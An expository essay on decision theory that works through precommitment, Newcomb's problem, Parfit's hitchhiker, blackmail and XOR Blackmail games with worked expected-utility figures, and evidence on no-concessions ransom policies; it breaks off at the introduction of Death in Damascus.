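# Precommitment against blackmailers and predictors: what it recommends, and whether it can be made a formal decision rule

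## Choosing against a predictor, and what it means to commit in advance

To precommit is to act now in a way that fixes a later choice. A general who burns the bridge behind his army precommits it to fight. A saver who locks her money away until she is sixty precommits not to spend it at forty.

Precommitment has a special use against people who forecast what an agent will do and act on the forecast before she chooses. A blackmailer who expects his victim to refuse has little reason to threaten her. In philosophers' thought experiments, a predictor sets out rewards or dangers according to the choice he expects. An agent can gain against either of them by binding herself beforehand, sometimes to an act that will look like a mistake when the time comes. Many writers also hold that an agent who never bound herself should still act as the best commitment would have required. Judging that claim,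 or stating it as an exact rule, requires some tools from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice.

### Expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, which we can write as a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if she performs the act.

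The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing after studying at 1, failing after studying at −8, passing without studying at 5 and failing without studying at −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. If she used the same probability of passing in both calculations, not studying would have the higher expected utility whatever that probability was, because 5 is greater than 1 and −2 is greater than −8. One option *dominates* another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Dominance is a safe guide only when the choice makes no difference to which state obtains, and decision theorists disagree about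 what "makes no difference" means.

The general formula, for an act A and possible states S₁, S₂ and so on, is

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

and the disagreement is about the words "if A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the two main readings. On evidential decision theory (EDT), the weight is the ordinary conditional probability, that is, the credence the agent has in the state on the supposition that she does A:

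EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

An EDT agent therefore picks the act whose performance would be the best news. On causal decision theory (CDT), the weight is the probability that the state would obtain if she were to do A:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A and Sᵢ)

where "A > S" abbreviates "if she were to do A, S would obtain". Robert Stalnaker suggested this reading in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. If the agent's act cannot affect a state, the probability of the conditional is simply the probability of the state, and it stays the same for every option she has.

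Computer scientists get a similar result with Judea Pearl's do-operator for causal models. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, writes the CDT weight as the probability of an outcome given do(A). This means setting the act to A, cutting its links to its causes, and then updating only on what the act would bring about.

Topper also works through a case that makes the causal reading attractive. Suppose that a gene both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth 5 and cancer −100, and the chance of cancer is 65% for someone who smokes and 26% for someone who doesn't. An EDT agent compares 5 − 65 = −60 for smoking with −26 for abstaining, so she doesn't smoke. A CDT agent reasons that her genes are already fixed, so smoking leaves her 5 better off either way. Abstaining looks like a mistake here,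 because it gives the agent more favorable evidence about her genes without changing them.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that made the split between the two theories famous, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he forecast that she would take both. She knows all this except which forecast he made.

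| | He forecast one box | He forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor's accuracy, q, be 99% whichever way she chooses, and let her utility be proportional to money. An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about the forecast:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

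She takes one box. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff for any q above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be very slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

A CDT agent reasons that the money is either already in the opaque box or not, and that her choice cannot change which. If her credence that it is there is p, the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000 × p and both boxes are worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. If she knows she reasons this way, she will also expect the predictor to have foreseen it, and will set p at 0.01. She then expects $11,000 from both boxes and $10,000 from the opaque box alone, so taking both still seems best to her, even though she expects a poor result.

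Nozick thought that both lines of reasoning seemed valid, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still introduces the problem that way. One-boxers argue that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the two-boxers' reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make them rich. It adds that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wished the agent well would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw. Philosophers have not reached a consensus after more than fifty years.

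The dispute nearly vanishes if the agent learns about the game before the predictor examines her and can bind herself then to take one box. Binding herself does affect what he puts in the box. By the CDT formula, binding herself is worth $990,000 and going in unbound is worth $11,000, so she should pay up to $979,000 for a device that would hold her to one box. An EDT agent would pay nothing for it, because she expects to take one box anyway. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a convinced two-boxer, calls it "uncontroversial" that someone who can commit to one box this early should do so.

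### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests that causal theorists are not the only people who ever need to bind themselves. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver around and offers her a great reward for a lift home, which he can pay only once they get there. He is transparent, so a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He is also "never self-denying", which means he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he was home, paying would be a pure loss, so he would not pay. He knows this and the driver can see that he does, so he spends the night in the desert.

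Parfit gives no figures, so suppose that the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, the reward is $1,000, and the driver reads his intentions correctly 99% of the time. A traveller who would pay gets 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 in expectation. One who would not pay gets a lift only when she misreads him, which is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 in expectation. While he is in the desert, he should therefore be willing to give up to $979,010 for some means of making himself pay. Once he is home, if he has no such means in place, paying loses him $1,000 and gains him nothing, because he has already had the lift.

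A traveller who follows EDT also keeps his money once he is home. Paying could be good news only about something he is still unsure of, and he is already certain that the driver brought him home. The driver can tell in advance that he won't pay, and so leaves him stranded.

Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide, in the desert, to keep his promise. If he knows that he never does what is worse for him, he also knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he does manage to decide it, he must have stopped believing that he never does what is worse for him. He would have been saved if he had been someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

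### How a smaller set of options can help

An agent who faces only the weather or a roulette wheel gains nothing by giving up an option, provided she can trust herself not to misuse it, because she can just leave it unused. Giving up an option can help her when she faces other people, because they respond to what they think she will do with the options she has.

The economist Thomas Schelling built much of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 retrospective, he quotes that line from the book's second chapter and recalls that he hit on the idea in graduate school. He thought of it as commitment, and observed that in bargaining, freedom may be no more than the freedom to capitulate. If a general burns the bridge behind his army, an enemy who hoped to frighten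 the army into retreat loses that hope when he sees the fire, and may prefer not to attack. The general benefits only if the enemy learns of the fire before making his own move.

The same thought applies to Parfit's traveller, who is stranded because he is free to keep the $1,000, and to the agent in Newcomb's problem, who loses about a million dollars because she is free to take the second box. But Schelling's enemy responds to a public act, while the driver and the predictor respond to the agent's state of mind, from which they work out what she will do. A private change in that state may be enough against them, and a public gesture that doesn't reflect it will achieve little.

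### Four things that people call precommitment

Writers use the word for at least four things, and a CDT agent can make use of only some of them.

The simplest way to commit is to use an outside mechanism that removes the unwanted option or penalizes it enough that the agent won't take it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which the agent in Newcomb's problem may first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that obliges her to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Taking the second box would then gain her $1,000 and cost her $2,000, so even a CDT agent takes only one. If she signs before the prediction, and the predictor is 99% accurate, she can expect $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, compared with $11,000 without the contract. If she signs after the prediction, the $300,000 is wasted. CDT agents can therefore use outside mechanisms as long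 as they act in time. The contract still leaves her a choice, though an easy one. Schwarz uses "committing" for something stronger, in which the agent makes her future self carry out the plan automatically, without deliberating.

The agent may instead change her own dispositions. Parfit's traveller would have got home if he had made himself trustworthy. In another of Parfit's cases, Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly and thoroughly irrational, so neither threats nor torture can influence him and the robber can only flee. Both changes have good causal effects, so a CDT agent has reason to make them if she can. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in Newcomb's problem a causal theorist may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition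 to take one box, but deny that taking one box is itself rational.

The condition "if she can" often fails, because drugs of this sort are usually unavailable. Parfit also considers people who could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for them. They might need a hypnotist to instil the belief and make them forget the visit, since few people can keep a belief when they remember that a hypnotist instilled it.

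A plan or resolution requires much less of the agent. She tells herself that she will take one box, but installs no mechanism and changes nothing else about herself. When she reaches the boxes she can still drop the resolution, and by the CDT formula she should. Schwarz explains why in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. On CDT, an agent controls only what she does at the present moment, and should treat her future acts like the acts of another person. When she chooses, she should likewise treat the self who made the resolution as another person, and the remembered resolution as that person's advice.

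An earlier self's advice can be worth following, because she may have had more time to think or known something the agent has since forgotten. Breaking her word may also harm the agent's sleep or reputation, and her utilities should then include that harm. But if she faces Newcomb's original problem, forgets nothing and cares only about the money, these reasons don't apply. Her earlier self recommended taking one box because the recommendation might influence the predictor. By the time she chooses, it can no longer do so, and she gets $1,000 more by ignoring it and taking both boxes. An accurate predictor will have foreseen this, so he will have given her resolution no weight unless it had already become a disposition to take one box.

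The last kind of commitment is one the agent never made. She meets the problem without warning, works out how she would have bound herself if she had had the chance, and considers acting accordingly. The commitment she would have made is her *ideal precommitment*. A CDT agent can't use it to bring anything about, because an act that never took place has no effects, but she can use it as a standard for judging her options. Whether it is rational to follow that standard is a separate question from whether it would have been good to bind herself, and the argument over it needs its own section.

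### Acts and policies, before and after

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each situation the agent might meet. Comparing policies can give a different verdict from comparing acts, even with the same CDT formula and credences. In the same post, Schwarz examines Arif Ahmed's example, Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the forecast was correct. Betting that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

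| Plan | He forecast one box | He forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the options are these four plans, taking both boxes and betting against him dominates taking one box and betting on him, since $175 beats $125 and −$25 beats −$75. Taking one box and betting against him also dominates taking both and betting on him. So a CDT agent who could settle everything at the start would never choose a plan that includes a bet on his accuracy. But once she has chosen her boxes, she evaluates the bet by itself. With a 99% accurate predictor, a bet that he was right is worth 0.99 × $25 − 0.01 × $75 = $24, and a bet that he was wrong is worth −$24. She therefore bets that he was right, even though her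 preferences haven't changed and she has learned nothing about what is in the box.

Schwarz does not think this refutes CDT. He argues that an agent who cannot choose a whole plan misdescribes her situation when she evaluates plans, because she assumes she controls choices she will make later or has already made. This is a fair defence of choosing act by act, but it also means that a CDT agent cannot expect her later self to carry out the plan that looks best now. She must either bind her later self or plan around what her later self will choose.

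The other difference is between judging before an observation and judging after it. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts in the million if he forecasts that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the $1,000 alone. Before she looks, she can compare two policies. If she will take just the million when it is there, and both boxes when it is not, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If she will take both boxes whatever she sees, she can expect $11,000. Once she looks and sees the million, taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 for certain, against $1,000,000 for taking one. A CDT agent takes both, and so, as Schwarz points out, does an EDT agent, who can see the million and no longer needs evidence about whether it is there. The hitchhiker is in the same position once he is home.

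To act as she would ideally have precommitted to act, an agent has to evaluate her policy, to which the predictor's forecast responds, and evaluate it as if she had not yet looked. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that choosing policies instead of acts is not enough by itself to recover the earlier verdict. If the agent compares policies but takes into account that the million is there, the policy of taking both boxes still comes out $1,000 ahead. If a CDT agent sets aside what she has seen but still evaluates the single act, she is back in the original Newcomb problem and takes both boxes. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the family of views on which agents should meet both requirements. Functional decision theory (FDT), whose formula comes later, combines them with a different account of what depends on a choice.

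"As if she had not yet looked" does not specify how far back she should go. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) notes that CDT's valuation of a policy can depend on the earlier moment from which one judges it. If she judges from a moment when her choice of policy can no longer affect the prediction, taking both boxes remains the better policy. If she judges from before her birth and imagines picking the genes that will determine how she chooses, taking one box can become the better policy, because the prediction may then depend on what she picks.

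## Blackmail: why a commitment to refuse pays

Parfit's robber flees because no threat can make a drugged man open his safe. A target of blackmail has a similar reason to make sure threats won't work on her. A small game shows how much she gains by doing this, and how it can go wrong.

A blackmailer knows a secret that would hurt his target if it came out. He can threaten her or leave her alone. If he threatens her, she can pay him or refuse, and if she refuses, he publishes the secret. The numbers below are utilities, so the payment can be worth more to him than it costs her.

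| | She pays if threatened | She refuses if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens her | She loses 10, he gains 20 | She loses 100, he loses 1 |
| He leaves her alone | Nobody gains or loses | Nobody gains or loses |

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, beginning with the last choice. Once the blackmailer has threatened his victim, she loses 10 by paying or 100 by refusing, so she pays. He can foresee this, and he gains 20 from a threat but nothing from leaving her alone, so he threatens her and she ends up 10 worse off.

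Now suppose she binds herself to refuse before he decides, and he can see that she has. He would now lose 1 by threatening her, so he leaves her alone and she loses nothing. She never has to carry out the refusal, which would have lost her 100. Binding herself was worth up to 10 to her, and CDT and EDT agree on this because the binding both causes him to stay away and is evidence that he will. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that an agent can sometimes be better off irrational, and gives blackmail as an example.

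The commitment has to be very reliable, though, because the blackmailer risks so little. If he thinks she will pay with probability r, a threat is worth 20r − (1 − r) to him, which is positive whenever r is above 1/21, or about 5%. If he knows her commitment holds 90% of the time, he still threatens her, because he expects to gain 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. She then loses 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 on average, whereas she would have lost only 10 without a commitment. If it holds 96% of the time, a threat is worth 0.04 × 20 − 0.96 × 1 = −0.16 to him, so he doesn't make one. A commitment he doesn't know about is even worse for her, because he threatens her anyway and she loses the full 100.

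A blackmailer who would lose more from a refusal is easier to deter. If he stood to lose 100 instead of 1, he would have to be more than 83% sure of payment for a threat to be worth making.

Another assumption of the game is that he publishes when she refuses. Publishing at that point would leave him 1 worse off than keeping quiet, so if he were still free to choose he would keep quiet, and she could safely refuse. The threat works only if he has bound himself too, or if she believes he has.

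### A blackmailer who forecasts the answer

Some blackmailers can predict that a target will refuse, even without a public commitment. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes a case called Counterfactual Blackmail, in which the target is an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher can predict the agent's behaviour perfectly from its source code, and he has written a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus will go off unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. He is very risk-averse, so he will deploy it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

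When the virus is already in place, a CDT agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million or more, and pays. The researcher can work this out from the agent's code, so he deploys the virus. He would not have deployed it against an agent that was going to refuse.

Real predictors make mistakes, and a mistake does serious harm to someone who refuses. Suppose that in the first game the blackmailer forecasts whether his target would pay if threatened. He is right with probability q, whether she would pay or refuse, and he threatens her only if he forecasts that she would pay. If her policy is to pay, he threatens her with probability q, and she loses 10q on average. If her policy is to refuse, he threatens her only when he misjudges her, with probability 1 − q, and she loses 100 × (1 − q) on average.

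Write D for the demand and L for the loss from a refused threat. Refusing is the better policy when

(1 − q) × L < q × D

which rearranges to

q > L / (L + D)

In this game the threshold is 100/110, or about 0.91.

| Accuracy (q) | Average loss if she would pay | Average loss if she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 1 |

The threshold for taking one box in Newcomb's problem was a predictor accuracy of only 0.5005. The blackmailer's target needs a much more accurate predictor to justify a policy of refusing, because she risks ten times the sum she hopes to save. The threshold would be 150/250 = 0.6 with the sums in Counterfactual Blackmail, and about 0.999 if a blackmailer demanded $1,000 and threatened a loss of $1,000,000. A policy of refusing is therefore hardest to justify when the demand is small relative to the threatened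 loss.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use those last figures in a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target, and a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours will stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay. The threat is believable because she can't stop the program if the target refuses.

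In the paper's version with an imperfect predictor, the blackmailer always threatens a target who would pay and has a 0.0009 probability of threatening one who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000 for certain, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. Refusing is better as long as the chance of a mistaken threat stays below D/L, which is 0.1% here. The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent should pay, but this looks like a slip, since a refuser would then lose only $110 on average. At 0.11% she would lose $1,100 on average, and paying would be better.

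Once the threat has arrived, EDT and CDT agents both pay, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that either would have paid beforehand for a chance to bind herself to refuse. At 99% accuracy in the 10/100 game, such a chance is worth up to 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, provided that she can take it before the blackmailer makes his forecast. (In a variant called Retro Blackmail, he already has the agent's source code when the chance comes, which makes the timing a problem in itself.)

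An FDT agent refuses even after the blackmail letter arrives, without having committed herself in advance. She asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave the answer "refuse" wherever anyone ran or predicted it. The blackmailer predicts it when he makes his forecast, so in that case he would almost certainly never have sent the letter. In the imperfect-predictor version, she refuses although she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. The averages above show that hers is the better policy to have when the blackmailer makes his forecast, but they don't by themselves show that she should stick to it once the forecast has turned out wrong.

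### When a policy of refusing fails

The calculation assumes that every blackmailer acts on his forecast, but angry or badly informed ones may threaten everybody. Suppose that a share f of blackmailers do so, and that the rest forecast with 99% accuracy and act on the forecast. Someone who would pay then loses 9.9 + 0.1f on average, and someone who would refuse loses 1 + 99f. Refusing loses less only while f is below about 9%. The threshold is this low because each blackmailer who threatens everybody costs a refuser 100 and a payer only 10.

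Refusal must also leave the blackmailer worse off. If he could publish the secret without any loss to himself, or would enjoy doing it, expecting a refusal would give him no reason to hold back. Whether someone who would do the damage anyway is making a threat at all is a separate, difficult question.

An agent who could tell which blackmailers forecast her response would do better to refuse them and pay the others, although blackmailers who forecast would then have a reason to pretend they don't.

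### XOR Blackmail

In the cases so far, someone threatens to make things worse for the target. In *XOR Blackmail*, an agent loses money because of a letter whose sender threatens nothing. The case comes from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein that argues for FDT. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", and "A XOR B" is true when exactly one of A and B is true.

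A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An accurate predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and forecasts what she would do if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay him on receiving the letter.

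The letter explains the arrangement, and it has now arrived. Should she pay?

Let the chance of termites be 1%, and let the predictor be infallible.

| Her policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | Letter, she loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, she loses $1,000,000 | No letter, she loses nothing |

The average losses are

Pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

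Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

She has the same chance of termites under either policy. The only effect of a policy of paying is that she gets a letter and loses $1,000 when her house is sound.

An EDT agent still pays. After receiving the letter, she reasons that if she pays, she must be in the first situation, where she has no termites and loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she must be in the second and loses $1,000,000, so paying is much better news. The original 1% chance of termites doesn't affect this comparison, and she would reason the same way if it had been one in a million.

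Her verdict doesn't depend on a perfect predictor either. If he is 99% accurate, then given the letter, her chance of having termites is 50% if she refuses and about 0.01% if she pays. She therefore expects to lose $500,000 if she refuses and about $1,100 if she pays. The predictor can collect from agents like her in nearly every case where the house is sound, and they get only good news that would have been true anyway.

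Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version, Evidential Blackmail, uses larger sums. The bad news is a scandal at a company in which an artificial agent has invested. The agent gives the scandal a probability of 0.4% and would lose $150 million if it happened, and the blackmailer asks for $100 million by letter. On average, a policy of paying loses 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million, and a policy of refusing loses $0.6 million.

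### How the other agents come to refuse

A CDT agent looks at what her payment would bring about. It can't remove termites or bring them in, so

P(termites | do(pay)) = P(termites | do(refuse))

If the letter leaves her with credence t, she expects to lose t × $1,000,000 + $1,000 by paying and t × $1,000,000 by refusing, so refusing is $1,000 better for any value of t.

An FDT agent also refuses, but she imagines the alternatives differently. If her decision procedure answered "pay", the predictor would have forecast payment and sent the letter in different circumstances, but the house would have been in the same condition. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by asking what would have happened if a refuser who has termites and received the letter had paid. According to CDT, she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, so an infallible predictor would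 have made a mistake. According to FDT, she would not have received the letter.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a slightly different figure for the payer's average loss. Its formula has her losing $1,001,000 if there are termites and $1,000 if there are none, which averages $11,000 at a 1% chance of termites. But an infallible predictor sends a payer no letter when there are termites, so she doesn't pay the $1,000 in that case, and the correct average is $10,990. This reduces the refuser's advantage from $1,000 to $990, but refusing is still better. For any chance of termites p, the advantage is $1,000 × (1 − p), which is positive unless termites are certain.

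An EDT agent who chose her policy before the letter could arrive would also refuse. At that stage, her policy would be no evidence about whether her house has termites, so she would put their probability at 1% either way and compare an expected loss of $10,990 from paying with $10,000 from refusing. She would spend up to $990 to bind herself, because she expects that her later self, holding the letter, will pay. This reverses Newcomb's problem, where only the CDT agent needed a binding device.

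Unlike the 10/100 game, XOR Blackmail has no accuracy threshold. A refuser never pays and loses nothing by refusing, so refusing is the better policy however inaccurate the predictor is.

### Evidentialist replies

Evidentialists' standard answer to cases such as the gene that causes both smoking and cancer is the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. If the gene works by giving people a craving, then an agent who notices her craving already has whatever evidence it provides about her genes, and smoking gives her no further evidence about them. An EDT agent who knows her own desires can therefore smoke.

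Yudkowsky and Soares argue that self-knowledge does not help with XOR Blackmail. The letter connects termites with the payment itself, so paying still implies that there are none, however well the agent understands her own inclinations. Requiring that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best on the assumption that she will make it, does not help either, because an EDT agent who is sure she will pay still thinks paying best. EDT recommends refusing only to an agent who is already certain that she will refuse. She gives paying zero probability, so probabilities conditional on paying are undefined and she can't work out what would be true if she paid.

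Another reply is to let the EDT agent choose as she would have chosen before the letter came. This avoids the problem and keeps the evidential reading of "if A" in the expected-utility formula. But it gives up the principle, which evidentialists have usually accepted, that an agent should choose in light of everything she knows at the time. The resulting view is a version of updateless decision theory.

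A more surprising reply depends on how the predictor makes his forecast. Suppose he always runs a detailed simulation of the woman reading his letter. When she finds herself reading it, she can't tell whether she is the real woman or the simulated one. Someone has this experience whether or not there are termites, so she may conclude that it is no evidence about the house. Her credence in termites then stays at 1% whatever she does, so she refuses. But if she gives more weight to possibilities that contain more readers like her, her credence in termites is about 0.5% if she pays and about 2% if she refuses. That difference is worth far more than $1,000 to her, so she pays. The reply therefore helps only evidentialists who hold certain views about how to reason from one's own existence, and only if the predictor works this way.

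An evidentialist can also stand by the verdict that the woman should pay. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. She has received the letter, so on this view she has no reason to care about the averages for people who haven't.

The payers who receive a letter are better off than the refusers who do because of how the predictor chooses whom to write to. Suppose 10,000 people would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 100 in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 9,900 payers whose houses are sound and to the 100 refusers whose houses are infested. Paying did not keep the payers' houses sound, and each of them would have kept $1,000 as a refuser. David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and the charge seems fair here. Whether it also fits EDT's advice to take one box in Newcomb's problem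 is more open to dispute. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* discusses that question.

XOR Blackmail is a weaker objection to EDT if the complaint is only that EDT agents end up poorer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes another case, with a series of choices, where EDT agents predictably do worse than CDT agents. But he holds that for almost any two theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other. If he is right, the average losses of $10,990 and $10,000 can't refute EDT on their own, just as the poverty of two-boxers can't refute CDT. The stronger objection to paying is that it doesn't help the woman.

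### Evidence from ransom policies

Governments have applied the argument of the 10/100 game to kidnapping for decades. In March 1973 the terrorist group Black September seized American diplomats in Khartoum, and President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers killed two Americans and a Belgian within hours. Refusing concessions to terrorist kidnappers has been American policy ever since, and its defenders' main argument is that it deters further kidnappings.

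Jenkins, who had studied hostage-taking at the research institute RAND since 1972, reviewed the evidence in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018). Simple counts of kidnappings show no clear effect of the policy. A University of Maryland database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. The United States and the United Kingdom, which refuse concessions most openly, also had the most citizens kidnapped, with 149 cases for the United Kingdom compared with 143 for France and 108 for Germany.

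But counts like these can't show whether refusing to pay deters kidnappers. There may be more Americans and Britons in dangerous places, or kidnappers may prefer them for political reasons. And nobody can observe how many Americans would have been kidnapped if the United States had paid.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to estimate that missing figure. They modelled kidnappings as random events with an average rate, and estimated the dates at which that rate changed. They did this for three groups: the United States and the United Kingdom; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries with a reputation for paying, among them France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They estimated that kidnappers' success in getting concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26%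 to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

According to Jenkins's account of the study, concessions raised the typical rate of kidnappings by 80% for the European Union after 2006 and by 72% for the ten paying countries after 2008. The United States and the United Kingdom avoided an 87% increase by refusing. This agrees with the game, where a target who pays attracts threats. However, the 87% depends on the model being right about what would have happened if the two countries had paid.

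The groups also differed less in practice than in reputation. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers obtained concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans, 10.4% of those involving Britons, and only 23.8% of those involving citizens of the ten paying countries. Eight of those ten countries belong to the European Union, so the second and third groups overlap heavily.

Other researchers found no sign that paying makes a country's citizens more likely to become hostages. Jenkins cites a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at the US military academy at West Point, who concluded that jihadist groups mostly take whoever is within reach, and that nationality matters more to what happens afterwards. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a 2017 report from the Washington think tank New America, examined the cases of 1,185 Western hostages and found no clear link between a country's ransom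 policy and the number of its citizens kidnapped. It counted 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons, and attributed the kidnappings mainly to general instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

If kidnappers take whoever is within reach, one country's refusal can have little effect on them. Some of their hostages will come from countries that pay and some from countries that don't, and they will carry on as long as kidnapping is profitable overall. A kidnapper with the payoffs in the 10/100 game would need someone to pay for only one hostage in 21. Refusal by every government might have more effect, but even the countries with the firmest policies have not kept concessions below that rate.

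Jenkins gives further reasons why refusal may not deter, and most of them correspond to assumptions of the game that fail in practice. Some kidnappers have never heard of the American policy. Others don't believe it, with some reason. The Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon, and families and companies often pay when governments won't. Many kidnappers gain even if nobody pays, because they get publicity and a shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame an obstinate government.

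Kidnappers in Argentina in the 1970s responded to what they expected their targets to do. When the government refused their demands, they turned to companies, which paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. In Brazil, where the government gave in, kidnappers obtained the release of 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in 1970 and then 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Jenkins tentatively thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnappings is stronger than the evidence that refusals deter them. Part of the reason must be that researchers can count kidnappings that follow a payment but not those that a refusal prevented.

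The harm from refusing is easier to see. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western hostages. New America reported that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had freed more than three-quarters of the 130 Westerners they took, but only two of the eight Americans. Hostility towards the United States probably accounts for some of this, as Jenkins points out. Still, these hostages are like a refuser whom the blackmailer has threatened anyway, and a policy of refusing is justified only if it prevents enough kidnappings to outweigh the harm to them. Nobody has shown convincingly that it does. Refusing also keeps money from terrorists, whether or not it deters kidnapping.

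In Jenkins's judgement, kidnappings fell because the authorities caught the kidnappers and broke up their organisations. Brazil made concessions, Uruguay refused them, and in Argentina companies paid while the government did not, yet kidnappings fell in all three countries by the middle of the 1970s as the authorities suppressed the groups responsible, often brutally. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnapping for ransom remains uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. The threat of arrest makes kidnapping risky whether or not anyone pays, so it can deter a kidnapper who does not know how his victim's family or government will respond.

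## Death in Damascus: the standard case and why it is unstable

A policy of refusing can protect a blackmailer's target, because a blackmailer who predicts a refusal leaves her alone. In Death in Damascus, the predictor comes for the agent whatever she decides, and his forecast determines only where he goes. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, took the case from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The terrified man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. The man says he thought Death would look for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see him there because he knew they were to meet in Aleppo.

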